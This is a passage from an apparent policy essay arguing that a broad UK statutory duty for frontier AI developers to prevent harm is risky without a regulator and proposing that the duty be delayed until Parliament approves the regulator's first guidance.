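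The objection is strongest against a broad duty that a regulator fills in, such as the duty to prevent harm that a British parliamentary committee proposed in November. Parliament would pass one general sentence, and the regulator would decide through guidance and enforcement what developers had to do, so it could respond to a new danger within weeks. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, favours broad principles because companies can meet them in different ways, which can lower costs. It adds that such rules need guidance and capable institutions to reduce legal uncertainty.

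Britain has no regulator for frontier AI that could write this guidance. The Tony Blair Institute argued against giving the job to the government's testing institute because developers might stop trusting it as an independent technical body. Until ministers choose another body, companies would have to guess what a duty to prevent harm required, and Parliament would have little idea of what it had approved. Parliament could deal with both problems by delaying the duty until the regulator has published its first guidance and Parliament has voted to approve it.
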